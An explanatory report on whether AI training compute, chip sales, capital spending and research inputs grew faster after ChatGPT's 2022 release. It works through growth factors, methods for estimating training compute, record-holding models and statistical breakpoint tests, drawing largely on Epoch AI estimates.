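# Whether compute, capital spending and researcher headcount in AI grew faster after 2022

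## What it means for an input to grow faster

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes computing power, chips, research staff and money. Developers have been using more of each for well over a decade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation behind notable AI models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and May 2024. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the companies that build such systems have since spent far more on them. Since about 2024 the best systems have also improved faster on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models.

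Computing power, chips, capital spending, investment and research staff are inputs to making AI systems, while benchmark scores are an output. Better methods are somewhere in between, because researchers often use a lot of computing power on experiments to find them, and the methods then produce more from the same quantity of input.

Whether the inputs explain the faster gains on benchmarks depends on whether each input's growth rate rose after 2022 and, if so, whether the rise was large enough and early enough to account for those gains. It is harder than it seems to tell whether growth sped up, because an input can set a record every quarter without growing any faster than before.

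### Growth factor, doubling time and speed-up

The growth factor of a quantity is how many times larger it becomes in a year. A company that had 10,000 chips a year ago and has 25,000 now has a growth factor of 2.5, usually written "2.5x a year". The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth factor. With growth factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. A quantity growing 2x a year doubles every 12 months, 2.5x about every 9, 4x every 6, and 6x in a little under 5. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, and gives the equivalent doubling time of 7 months.

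A speed-up is a rise in the growth factor. Suppose a firm owns 100 chips and doubles its holding every year, to 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600. Its purchases grow from 100 chips in the first year to 800 in the fourth, but its growth has not sped up, because the growth factor is 2 throughout. If it had gone from 400 chips to 1,200 instead of 800, its growth would have sped up, because the growth factor would have risen to 3.

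News about AI spending mostly covers the level or the yearly increase, and neither shows whether growth sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Spending rose about ninetyfold in roughly three years, but a steady growth factor of a little above 4 a year would produce the same rise. Detecting a speed-up takes at least three data points, because the growth factor over one period has to be compared with that over another.

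Analysts draw trends like these on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600. The doubling firm's chips make a straight line on this scale. On an ordinary scale they make a curve that seems to take off near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart stops. On the logarithmic scale, a steeper line means a higher growth factor, and an upward bend means growth has sped up. To measure the steepness, analysts fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data, ln *y* = *a* + *bt*, with *t* in years. The growth factor is then e to the power *b*. Epoch AI's 3.3x came from a fit of this kind.

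A speed-up in growth can be easy to miss on a logarithmic chart. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) plots the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on such a chart, and the line looks close to straight. Yet revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. The 2026 figure is the least certain because Todd scaled it up from part of a year, and a few strong months can inflate such an estimate. Even without it, growth sped up between 2024 and 2025.

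The growth rate of compute also depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic operations, dollars or watts, all of which are fair measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the existing capacity of the large chip clusters on which developers train and run models. In the leading clusters, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6x a year, so total performance grew about 2.5x a year. The cost of the hardware grew only 1.9x a year, and its power needs 2.0x. A new generation of chips could speed up growth in operations while spending kept growing at the same rate.

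### Stock and flow

A stock is the total that exists on a given date, such as the chips now installed in the world's data centers. A flow is the amount added over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. Capital spending is a flow. Headcount is a stock, and hiring is the flow that adds to it. The stock and flow of the same input can grow at different rates at the same time, so growth in one can speed up without growth in the other speeding up.

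Suppose that nobody retires any chips, and that the computing capacity chipmakers add each year has doubled annually for a long time, so the total has doubled annually too. Additions then jump sixfold in a single year and grow 2.5x a year after that.

| Year | Added during the year | Growth factor of additions | Stock at year's end | Growth factor of that stock | Growth factor of the average stock in use during the year |
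|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0x | 200 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 200 | 2.0x | 400 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6.0x | 1,600 | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| 4 | 3,000 | 2.5x | 4,600 | 2.9x | 3.1x |
| 5 | 7,500 | 2.5x | 12,100 | 2.6x | 2.7x |
| 6 | 18,750 | 2.5x | 30,850 | 2.5x | 2.6x |

The stock never grows sixfold, because the chips from earlier years dilute the jump. It grows 4.0x in the year of the surge, then 2.9x and 2.6x, although additions are by then growing at a constant 2.5x. The last column averages the stock at the start and end of each year, which is closer to what developers can use. This average spreads the surge almost equally over two years, growing 3.3x in year 3 and 3.1x in year 4. The stock figures alone would show a smaller, longer surge followed by a slowdown over several years, whereas growth in additions falls once, in year 4, and then stays constant.

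The surge in the example resembles a real one. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023, when buyers rushed for Nvidia's new H100 chip after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. (The 2x growth before the surge is an assumption made for the example.) Epoch AI also estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7x over the year before, so the stock grew faster than the additions, as in years 4 and 5 of the table.

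The same numbers explain the 3.3x annual growth that Epoch AI found by fitting a single line to all the sales since 2022. One year at 6x and two at 2.5x average out to about 3.3x a year, although sales grew faster than that during the surge and slower after it. How much faster chip sales grew after 2022 therefore depends on the window. In the example, they grew much faster in year 3 than before the surge, and slightly faster from year 4 on.

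### ChatGPT's release and the benchmark speed-up

ChatGPT's release increased demand for AI but marked no leap in the technology. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its announcement that it had made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the demand. In a press account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, staff bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. If that reception led investors and cloud companies to spend more, the effect should appear in 2023 and later. An input whose growth was already speeding up in 2021 needs some other explanation.

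The second date is April 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) connects the change with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

The two dates are about sixteen months apart, and the order of events matters. Before more money can raise a benchmark score, a developer has to order and install chips, train a model for weeks or months, and test it. An input that sped up in 2023 could have contributed to the models of 2024. One that first sped up in 2025 came too late to start the faster climb in scores, though it may have helped to keep it going. More computing power can also help more slowly, by letting researchers run more experiments and find better methods before they train better models.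 Uncertainty about the second date weakens this test. Epoch AI's 90% interval for it runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and a break at the early end would fall less than four months after ChatGPT's release, which is hardly enough time for new money to produce new models.

An increase in compute growth can sound large and still be too small to explain faster gains in benchmark scores. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a benchmark index. Compute that grows 4x a year doubles twice a year. For the index to climb twice as fast with nothing else changed, compute would have to double four times a year, which means growing 16x a year. A rise from 4x to 5x a year only increases the number of doublings from 2 to about 2.3. Benchmarks may not follow this rule exactly, and methods did change in 2024, but the calculation gives a rough sense of how much compute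 growth would have to speed up to explain the scores by itself.

### What researchers observe and what they infer

No public register records how much computing power AI developers use or how many people work on their models. Researchers estimate the inputs from what companies disclose, and part of the final figure is inferred whatever kind of evidence they use.

| Evidence | What researchers observe directly | What they infer |
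|---|---|---|
| Training compute of single models | Model size, quantity of training data or chip-hours, where a developer publishes them | The number of arithmetic operations used in training |
| Chip sales | Chipmakers' revenue and other disclosures | How many chips of each type buyers received, and their combined capacity |
| Capital spending of the largest data center operators | Total spending on buildings, servers and chips in the companies' accounts | The part of it that serves AI |
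| AI developers' own spending on compute | Totals that companies disclose or reporters obtain | How much goes to research and how much to running finished models for users |
| Private and venture investment | The size, date and recipient of announced deals | When the recipient spends the money, and on what |
| Research staff | Headcounts, job titles and names that are public | Who does research, and how much each person contributes |

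The gap between the second column and the third varies a good deal. A company's total capital spending is audited, but the AI share of it is a judgment. Epoch AI's chip figures track sales, and a chip that Nvidia sold in December may not be running until spring. The split of compute between uses is an estimate even for the best-known firms, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for only five developers.

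When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Such an estimate may be a reasonable guess at the model's size, but it is useless as evidence that compute explains benchmark scores, because it was derived from those scores.

All six kinds of evidence also cover only a few years since 2022, and the evidence on individual models rests on a modest number of estimates. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, close to the long-run trend, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval is wide enough to include either a sharp slowdown or a very large speed-up.

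## Training compute estimated model by model

Researchers fit trends in training compute to estimates for individual models, so the accuracy of a trend depends on those estimates. Until about 2022, developers often published enough about a model for outsiders to estimate its compute fairly closely. The companies that train the largest models now disclose much less, which makes the most important estimates for the years after ChatGPT the least certain.

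Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Estimating compute from chips and time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described two ways to estimate the compute of a training run, and Epoch AI still uses both. One starts from the hardware:

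training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can do in a second. It is higher with 16-bit numbers than with more precise 32-bit ones. Utilization is the share of that peak that a real run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, puts utilization at around 30 to 50% for large runs.

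For the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or of 250 chips for ten. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak is 125 trillion operations a second, and that utilization was 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

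OpenAI had disclosed the chip-days, and Epoch AI supplied the number format and the utilization.

Even the chip count and training time for GPT-4, released in March 2023, come from leaked data. The data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at peak for 95 days would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At one-third utilization, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. It is 1.8 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilization for 90 days, and 3.4 × 10²⁵ at 50% for 100 days.

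### Estimating compute from model size and data

The other method counts the operations directly. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then has to work out how to change each parameter, and that backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Together they come to six operations per parameter per token:

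training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. At six floating-point operations per parameter per token, the estimate is about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, in line with the figure in Epoch AI's database.

A more detailed method is to count the operations in each layer of the model. Epoch AI did this for the model in the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and got 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token in the forward pass. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the operations per token by the number of tokens, and by three to include the backward pass, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's total. For models that send each token through only some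 of their parameters, the count includes only those parameters.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has the details, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilization. When it lacks the information for either method, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, which is imprecise and circular. Epoch AI tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

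### How wrong an estimate can be

Epoch AI labels its estimates by their 90% intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. Not knowing a language model's utilization during training adds little uncertainty, because utilization usually falls in a narrow range, but not knowing the number format can add more. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical model on one V100 chip for a week, but omitted details of the arithmetic that could change the compute estimate fourfold.

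Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, a margin of error of a factor of 31 would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than that of any model in Epoch AI's records. The leaked chip count and training duration narrow the range a great deal if they are right, but OpenAI has never confirmed them.

### Record holders before and after GPT-4

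The table below lists the main models that held the record for training compute after GPT-3. The dates and figures come from Epoch AI. The higher figure for Grok 3 is from Epoch AI's separate list of very large models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok 3 and Grok 4.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth factor since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
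| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1x a year |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5x a year |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x a year |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ or 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.0x or 6.3x a year |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5x or 1.2x a year |

Growth from one record to the next is too uneven to mean much, because it depends heavily on when a particular company finished a large run. Growth over longer intervals is steadier. Training compute rose about 68-fold in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 4.5x a year, and 24-fold in the 2.3 years from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 3.9x a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, it rose 4.3x a year using the lower estimate for Grok 3 and 4.9x a year using the higher one. On these estimates, the record kept growing at roughly its earlier pace after GPT-4.

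The comparison is fragile because GPT-4 is the end of one interval and the start of the other. If OpenAI used twice as much compute for GPT-4 as Epoch AI estimates, growth slowed from 5.8x a year before GPT-4 to 2.9x after it. If it used half as much, growth rose from 3.5x to 5.3x. An error of a factor of two is well inside any of Epoch AI's bands, so the record holders are not enough to show whether growth changed by a moderate amount. A very large change is unlikely, though, because growth of 16x a year from GPT-4 on would have produced a model of about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, some 26 times the compute of Grok 4.

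GPT-4 also counts as a pre-ChatGPT model, although it was released later. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so the public's response to ChatGPT can't have caused the increase in training compute from PaLM to GPT-4.

The estimates for xAI's models are based on company statements. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of Epoch AI's estimates, lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and on xAI's comparison of the earlier Grok 2 with GPT-4. Tom's Hardware reported Musk's statement that pretraining Grok 3 took ten times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Musk's statement implies about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining Grok 3, which is lower than the table's estimate.

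The estimate for Grok 4 is also uncertain because it builds on what Epoch AI knew about Grok 3. Epoch AI assumed how far xAI had scaled up from there and estimated that it used 246 million H100-hours, but warned that xAI's statements are often vague. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours would require roughly 57% utilization. That is above the usual range, so the hours or the total may be off, unless xAI did part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster.

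Epoch AI has two estimates of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and they differ by a factor of three. Its dated table has 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its list has 6.4 × 10²⁵, inferred from benchmark scores. The higher estimate is more plausible because it agrees with tmychow's account, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

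### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI also used the hardware formula to examine where the growth came from. It took 63 models published since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at their release, excluding any adapted from an existing model. For these models, it fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip.

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
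|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

The shares compare logarithms because the factors multiply. The three medians multiply to only about 3.6x a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap between this and the direct estimate to missing data, since chip counts and training times are known for different sets of models. When it multiplied the quantities for models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, close to the direct estimate. Utilization may also have risen by around 1.1x a year, but only 22 of the models had a figure for it.

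Each factor is an average over the whole period since 2018, so the breakdown cannot show whether any of them sped up after 2022. It does show that the compute of the largest runs could grow by more than 4x a year while the performance of the leading clusters grew only 2.5x, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found, because developers trained each model for longer.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* looked at 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release, and found that their training compute grew 4.8x a year. For 19 of them, it also calculated how much compute the same hardware would have supplied in a one-year run, and this grew only 3.2x a year. The two trends meet in about March 2029, when continued 4.8x growth would require runs of a full year. The analysis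 gives a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030, although the page's overview gives a much wider one, from 2026 to 2036.

Epoch AI treats one year as a practical limit on the length of a training run, because rivals release new models every few months and a long run locks a developer into old chips and methods. Suppose the computing power a developer can assemble triples every year. A two-year run that starts today on a fixed cluster does two units of work. A developer that waits a year and then trains for one year on a cluster three times as powerful does three units and finishes on the same day. Improvements in training methods strengthen the case for waiting. Under the most aggressive scenario in earlier work that Epoch AI cites, runs should not last longer than six months, so developers could reach the limit well before 2029.

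Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can keep growing 4.8x a year only if the computing power behind a single run grows that fast too, doubling about every five months. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Developers could also spread a run over several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a run cannot take a growing share of the world's chips forever.

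### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's numbered GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last, until GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. OpenAI has not published either total, so Epoch AI inferred this from how the models perform and what hardware the company had.

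Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that ability, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For most language models before late 2024, pretraining used about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance, so it could use 10 units for pretraining and 1 for post-training instead of 100 and 1. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data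 and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires many experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a small model, and a supply of good tasks, which takes time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding.

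Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 had each used a hundred times the compute of the model before, GPT-5's pretraining run would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP and occupied at least 200,000 of those chips, probably more, for months. OpenAI needed the same chips to serve ChatGPT's users and run experiments. Josh You also pointed out that a hundredfold increase every two years requires a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic.

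### What the figure for one model leaves out

While pretraining uses far more compute than reinforcement learning, growth in reinforcement learning barely changes a model's total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can scale up this new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. The table below applies that rate to a model with 100 units of pretraining compute.

| Time | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Growth in total over four months |
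|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| After 4 months | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.1x |
| After 8 months | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8x |
| After 12 months | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5x |

Over the first four months, post-training compute grows tenfold but total compute rises by only 9%, so the total barely reflects growth in the part responsible for most of the improvement. By the end of the year, post-training makes up nearly all of the total, and any further tenfold increase requires almost ten times as many chip-hours. For this reason, Epoch AI doubted in September 2025 that the pace could last much more than another year.

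Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released a month later, is 4.0 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek therefore used 18% more compute to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning an existing model separately, so the main column of its dataset can omit such increases.

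Much of a developer's compute never appears in any model's total. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, because OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also have a large model write training data for a smaller one. Whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one is a matter of convention, and the choice can change that total severalfold.

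The models that set compute records were often not the best ones. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models had used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the record had risen 24-fold. One of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, at an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The compute of the best models therefore grew much more slowly after GPT-4 than the record did, since even tripling in two and a half years is only about 1.6x a year.

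### The missing estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's dated table stops in September 2025, so it omits all models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It also omits GPT-5. In the autumn of 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, though larger runs may have gone unreported. If nobody had trained a larger model by September 2026, the record would have grown only about 2.5x a year since GPT-4. Matching the 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would have required a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

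GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month, is the best candidate with any public information. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Huang, who runs Nvidia, said they were Blackwell chips. The length of the run isn't public, so the chip count allows only a rough check. A Blackwell chip's peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 30 to 50% utilization 100,000 of them supply roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. One month would about match GPT-4.5, and two or three would pass Grok 4. Reaching 2.4 × 10²⁷ would take seven to twelve months, so Astra probably fell short of the earlier trend unless OpenAI used far more than 100,000 chips or trained for most of a year.

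## How the choice of models and break dates changes the trend

An error in one estimate can distort a comparison of six record-holding models. Fitting a trend line to dozens or hundreds of models reduces the effect of such errors, but the analyst must then choose which models to include and whether to let the slope change at some date. Either choice can change the estimated growth factor by more than a moderate speed-up would.

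### Four samples from one database

In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted trends to four overlapping samples. The broadest held 333 "notable" models released since 2010, meaning they were highly cited, set a benchmark record, mattered historically or had many users. The frontier sample kept only models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The third covered language models released since June 2017, when Google published the transformer. The fourth held the largest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and ranked each company's models only against its own.

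| Sample | Period | Growth factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models, recent | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
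| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Epoch AI labels some of these intervals 90% in one place and 80% in another, so their widths are approximate.

The 9.5x for language models differs from the other growth rates mostly because language models started far below the frontier. Google's first transformer, in June 2017, took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. An image model that Google published a month later took more than a hundred times as much. Language models could grow very fast while they closed that gap. By mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out, they were the largest models of any kind and could grow only as fast as the frontier. From then on the ten largest grew about 5x a year. A sample that starts in 2017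 therefore mixes a one-time catch-up with the growth of the frontier.

The cutoff for "frontier" matters much less. Epoch AI tried every running top *N* from 5 to 20, and the growth factor stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x. But a very small sample of only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

Epoch AI summarized the recent trend in training compute as growth of 4x to 5x a year and checked it by extrapolating from GPT-3. At those rates, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra fell within those ranges. Extending the same two lines to July 2025 gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁶, is near the bottom of that range.

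The newer figures are similar. Epoch AI fitted growth of 4.7x a year (90% interval 4.3x to 5.2x) to 428 notable models up to September 2025, although the headline on the same page still gives 4.4x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), counting the five largest at each date.

The rise from 4.1x to 4.7x for notable models may reflect changes in the data rather than a speed-up. Epoch AI revised old estimates and added models. Its *Data on AI Models* also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop, a criterion missing from the 2024 study. This criterion adds large models, most of them recent, so it would steepen the trend even if developers had not scaled up any faster.

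### Fitting and testing a breakpoint

To test for a change, an analyst compares a straight line with one that bends. With *y* for training compute and *t* for time in years, the bent line is

ln *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The last term is zero until the breakpoint *τ* and then grows steadily. The growth factor is e to the power *b* before the break and e to the power *b* + *c* after it, so growth speeds up if *c* is positive. A more flexible version also lets the line jump up or down at *τ*.

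The bent line always fits at least as well, because it can copy the straight one by setting *c* to zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for that freedom:

BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *p* × ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of models, *p* the number of fitted parameters, and RSS the sum of the squared distances between the data and the fitted line. The fit with the lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points to the score, so a bend has to reduce RSS noticeably to lower the total.

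Epoch AI calculated its intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a random sample of the same size from the original models, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted everything, including the break date. It repeated this 1,000 times and took the intervals from the spread of the results. Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of any break.

| Sample | Best-fitting break | Interval for the date | Growth factor after | BIC compared with one line | Resamples favoring the break |
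|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | December 2018, speed-up | November 2013 to October 2023 | 5.6x | 6.2 higher | 42% |
| Frontier models, without two outliers | January 2018, slowdown | October 2016 to August 2019 | 4.2x | 20.9 lower | 100% |
| Ten largest language models | June 2020, slowdown | April 2019 to December 2021 | 5.0x | 14.9 lower | 98% |
| Notable language models, jump allowed | November 2022, speed-up | January 2018 to November 2023 | 71x | 12.1 higher | 35% |

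Both breaks that pass the test are slowdowns, and both came before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the 2018 slowdown is that early deep-learning experiments used far less compute than was available, so their compute use could grow quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The speed-up among notable models is weak, and its most likely date is four years before ChatGPT.

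The fit in the last row reflects the mix of small and large models in a short window, not a real change in trend, even though its best break date is the month of ChatGPT's release. The estimated growth factor after that date is 71x a year, with an interval from 3.9x to 9,773x. At 71x a year, a typical notable language model in May 2024 would have used about 600 times as much compute as one eighteen months earlier. The BIC also rejects the fit by a wide margin.

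For Google DeepMind's models, the BIC favored a break with a jump in 2018, but the broken line did not better predict models held out of the fit, and Epoch AI kept the single line. Epoch AI also looked for a speed-up around Gemini 1.0 Ultra but found no decisive evidence, because whether growth rose or fell depended on details of the fit.

### Dates chosen after looking at the data

An ordinary significance test measures how often chance alone would produce such a good fit at one date fixed in advance. An analyst who tries every date and reports the best is more likely to find a good fit by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

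For the notable models, the speed-up in December 2018 was significant at the usual 5% level in a chi-squared test (p = 0.011), but a single line had the better BIC score.

One remedy, described in *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (2024), is to compute the test statistic at every candidate date and compare the largest value with the distribution it would have if nothing had changed. That distribution often depends on unknown features of the data and has to be simulated, so *Rbreak* (2026), a paper on software for finding breaks, uses the BIC instead where it has to make many such tests.

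The BIC can also indicate false breaks, because it treats each model's distance from the trend line as unrelated to the next one's, yet a developer's successive models share chips, budgets and staff. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, proves that in the extreme case where deviations from the trend fade slowly enough, the BIC will almost certainly indicate a break in a long series that has none. Nobody has shown that training compute behaves this way, but some dependence between models is likely, and it makes false breaks more common.

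Treating the break date as known also makes the growth estimate look more precise than it is. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' judgment about research experiments, fitted a break to one of its measures and found a doubling time of 3.0 months afterward. The interval was 1.7 to 5.0 months when the break date could vary between resamples and 2.3 to 4.8 months when it was fixed. The break that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark scores is also uncertain, because several curved trends fit those scores about equally well.

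November 2022 has an advantage over break dates found by searching the compute data, because the reason for choosing it comes from outside that data. A test at that date needs no correction for trying many dates, provided the analyst would have reported the result either way.

### What happened to the three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses 123 models going back to 1952 and places breaks at 2010 and late 2015. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 (1.5x a year), close to the pace of chip improvement, and every 5.7 months afterward (4.3x a year).

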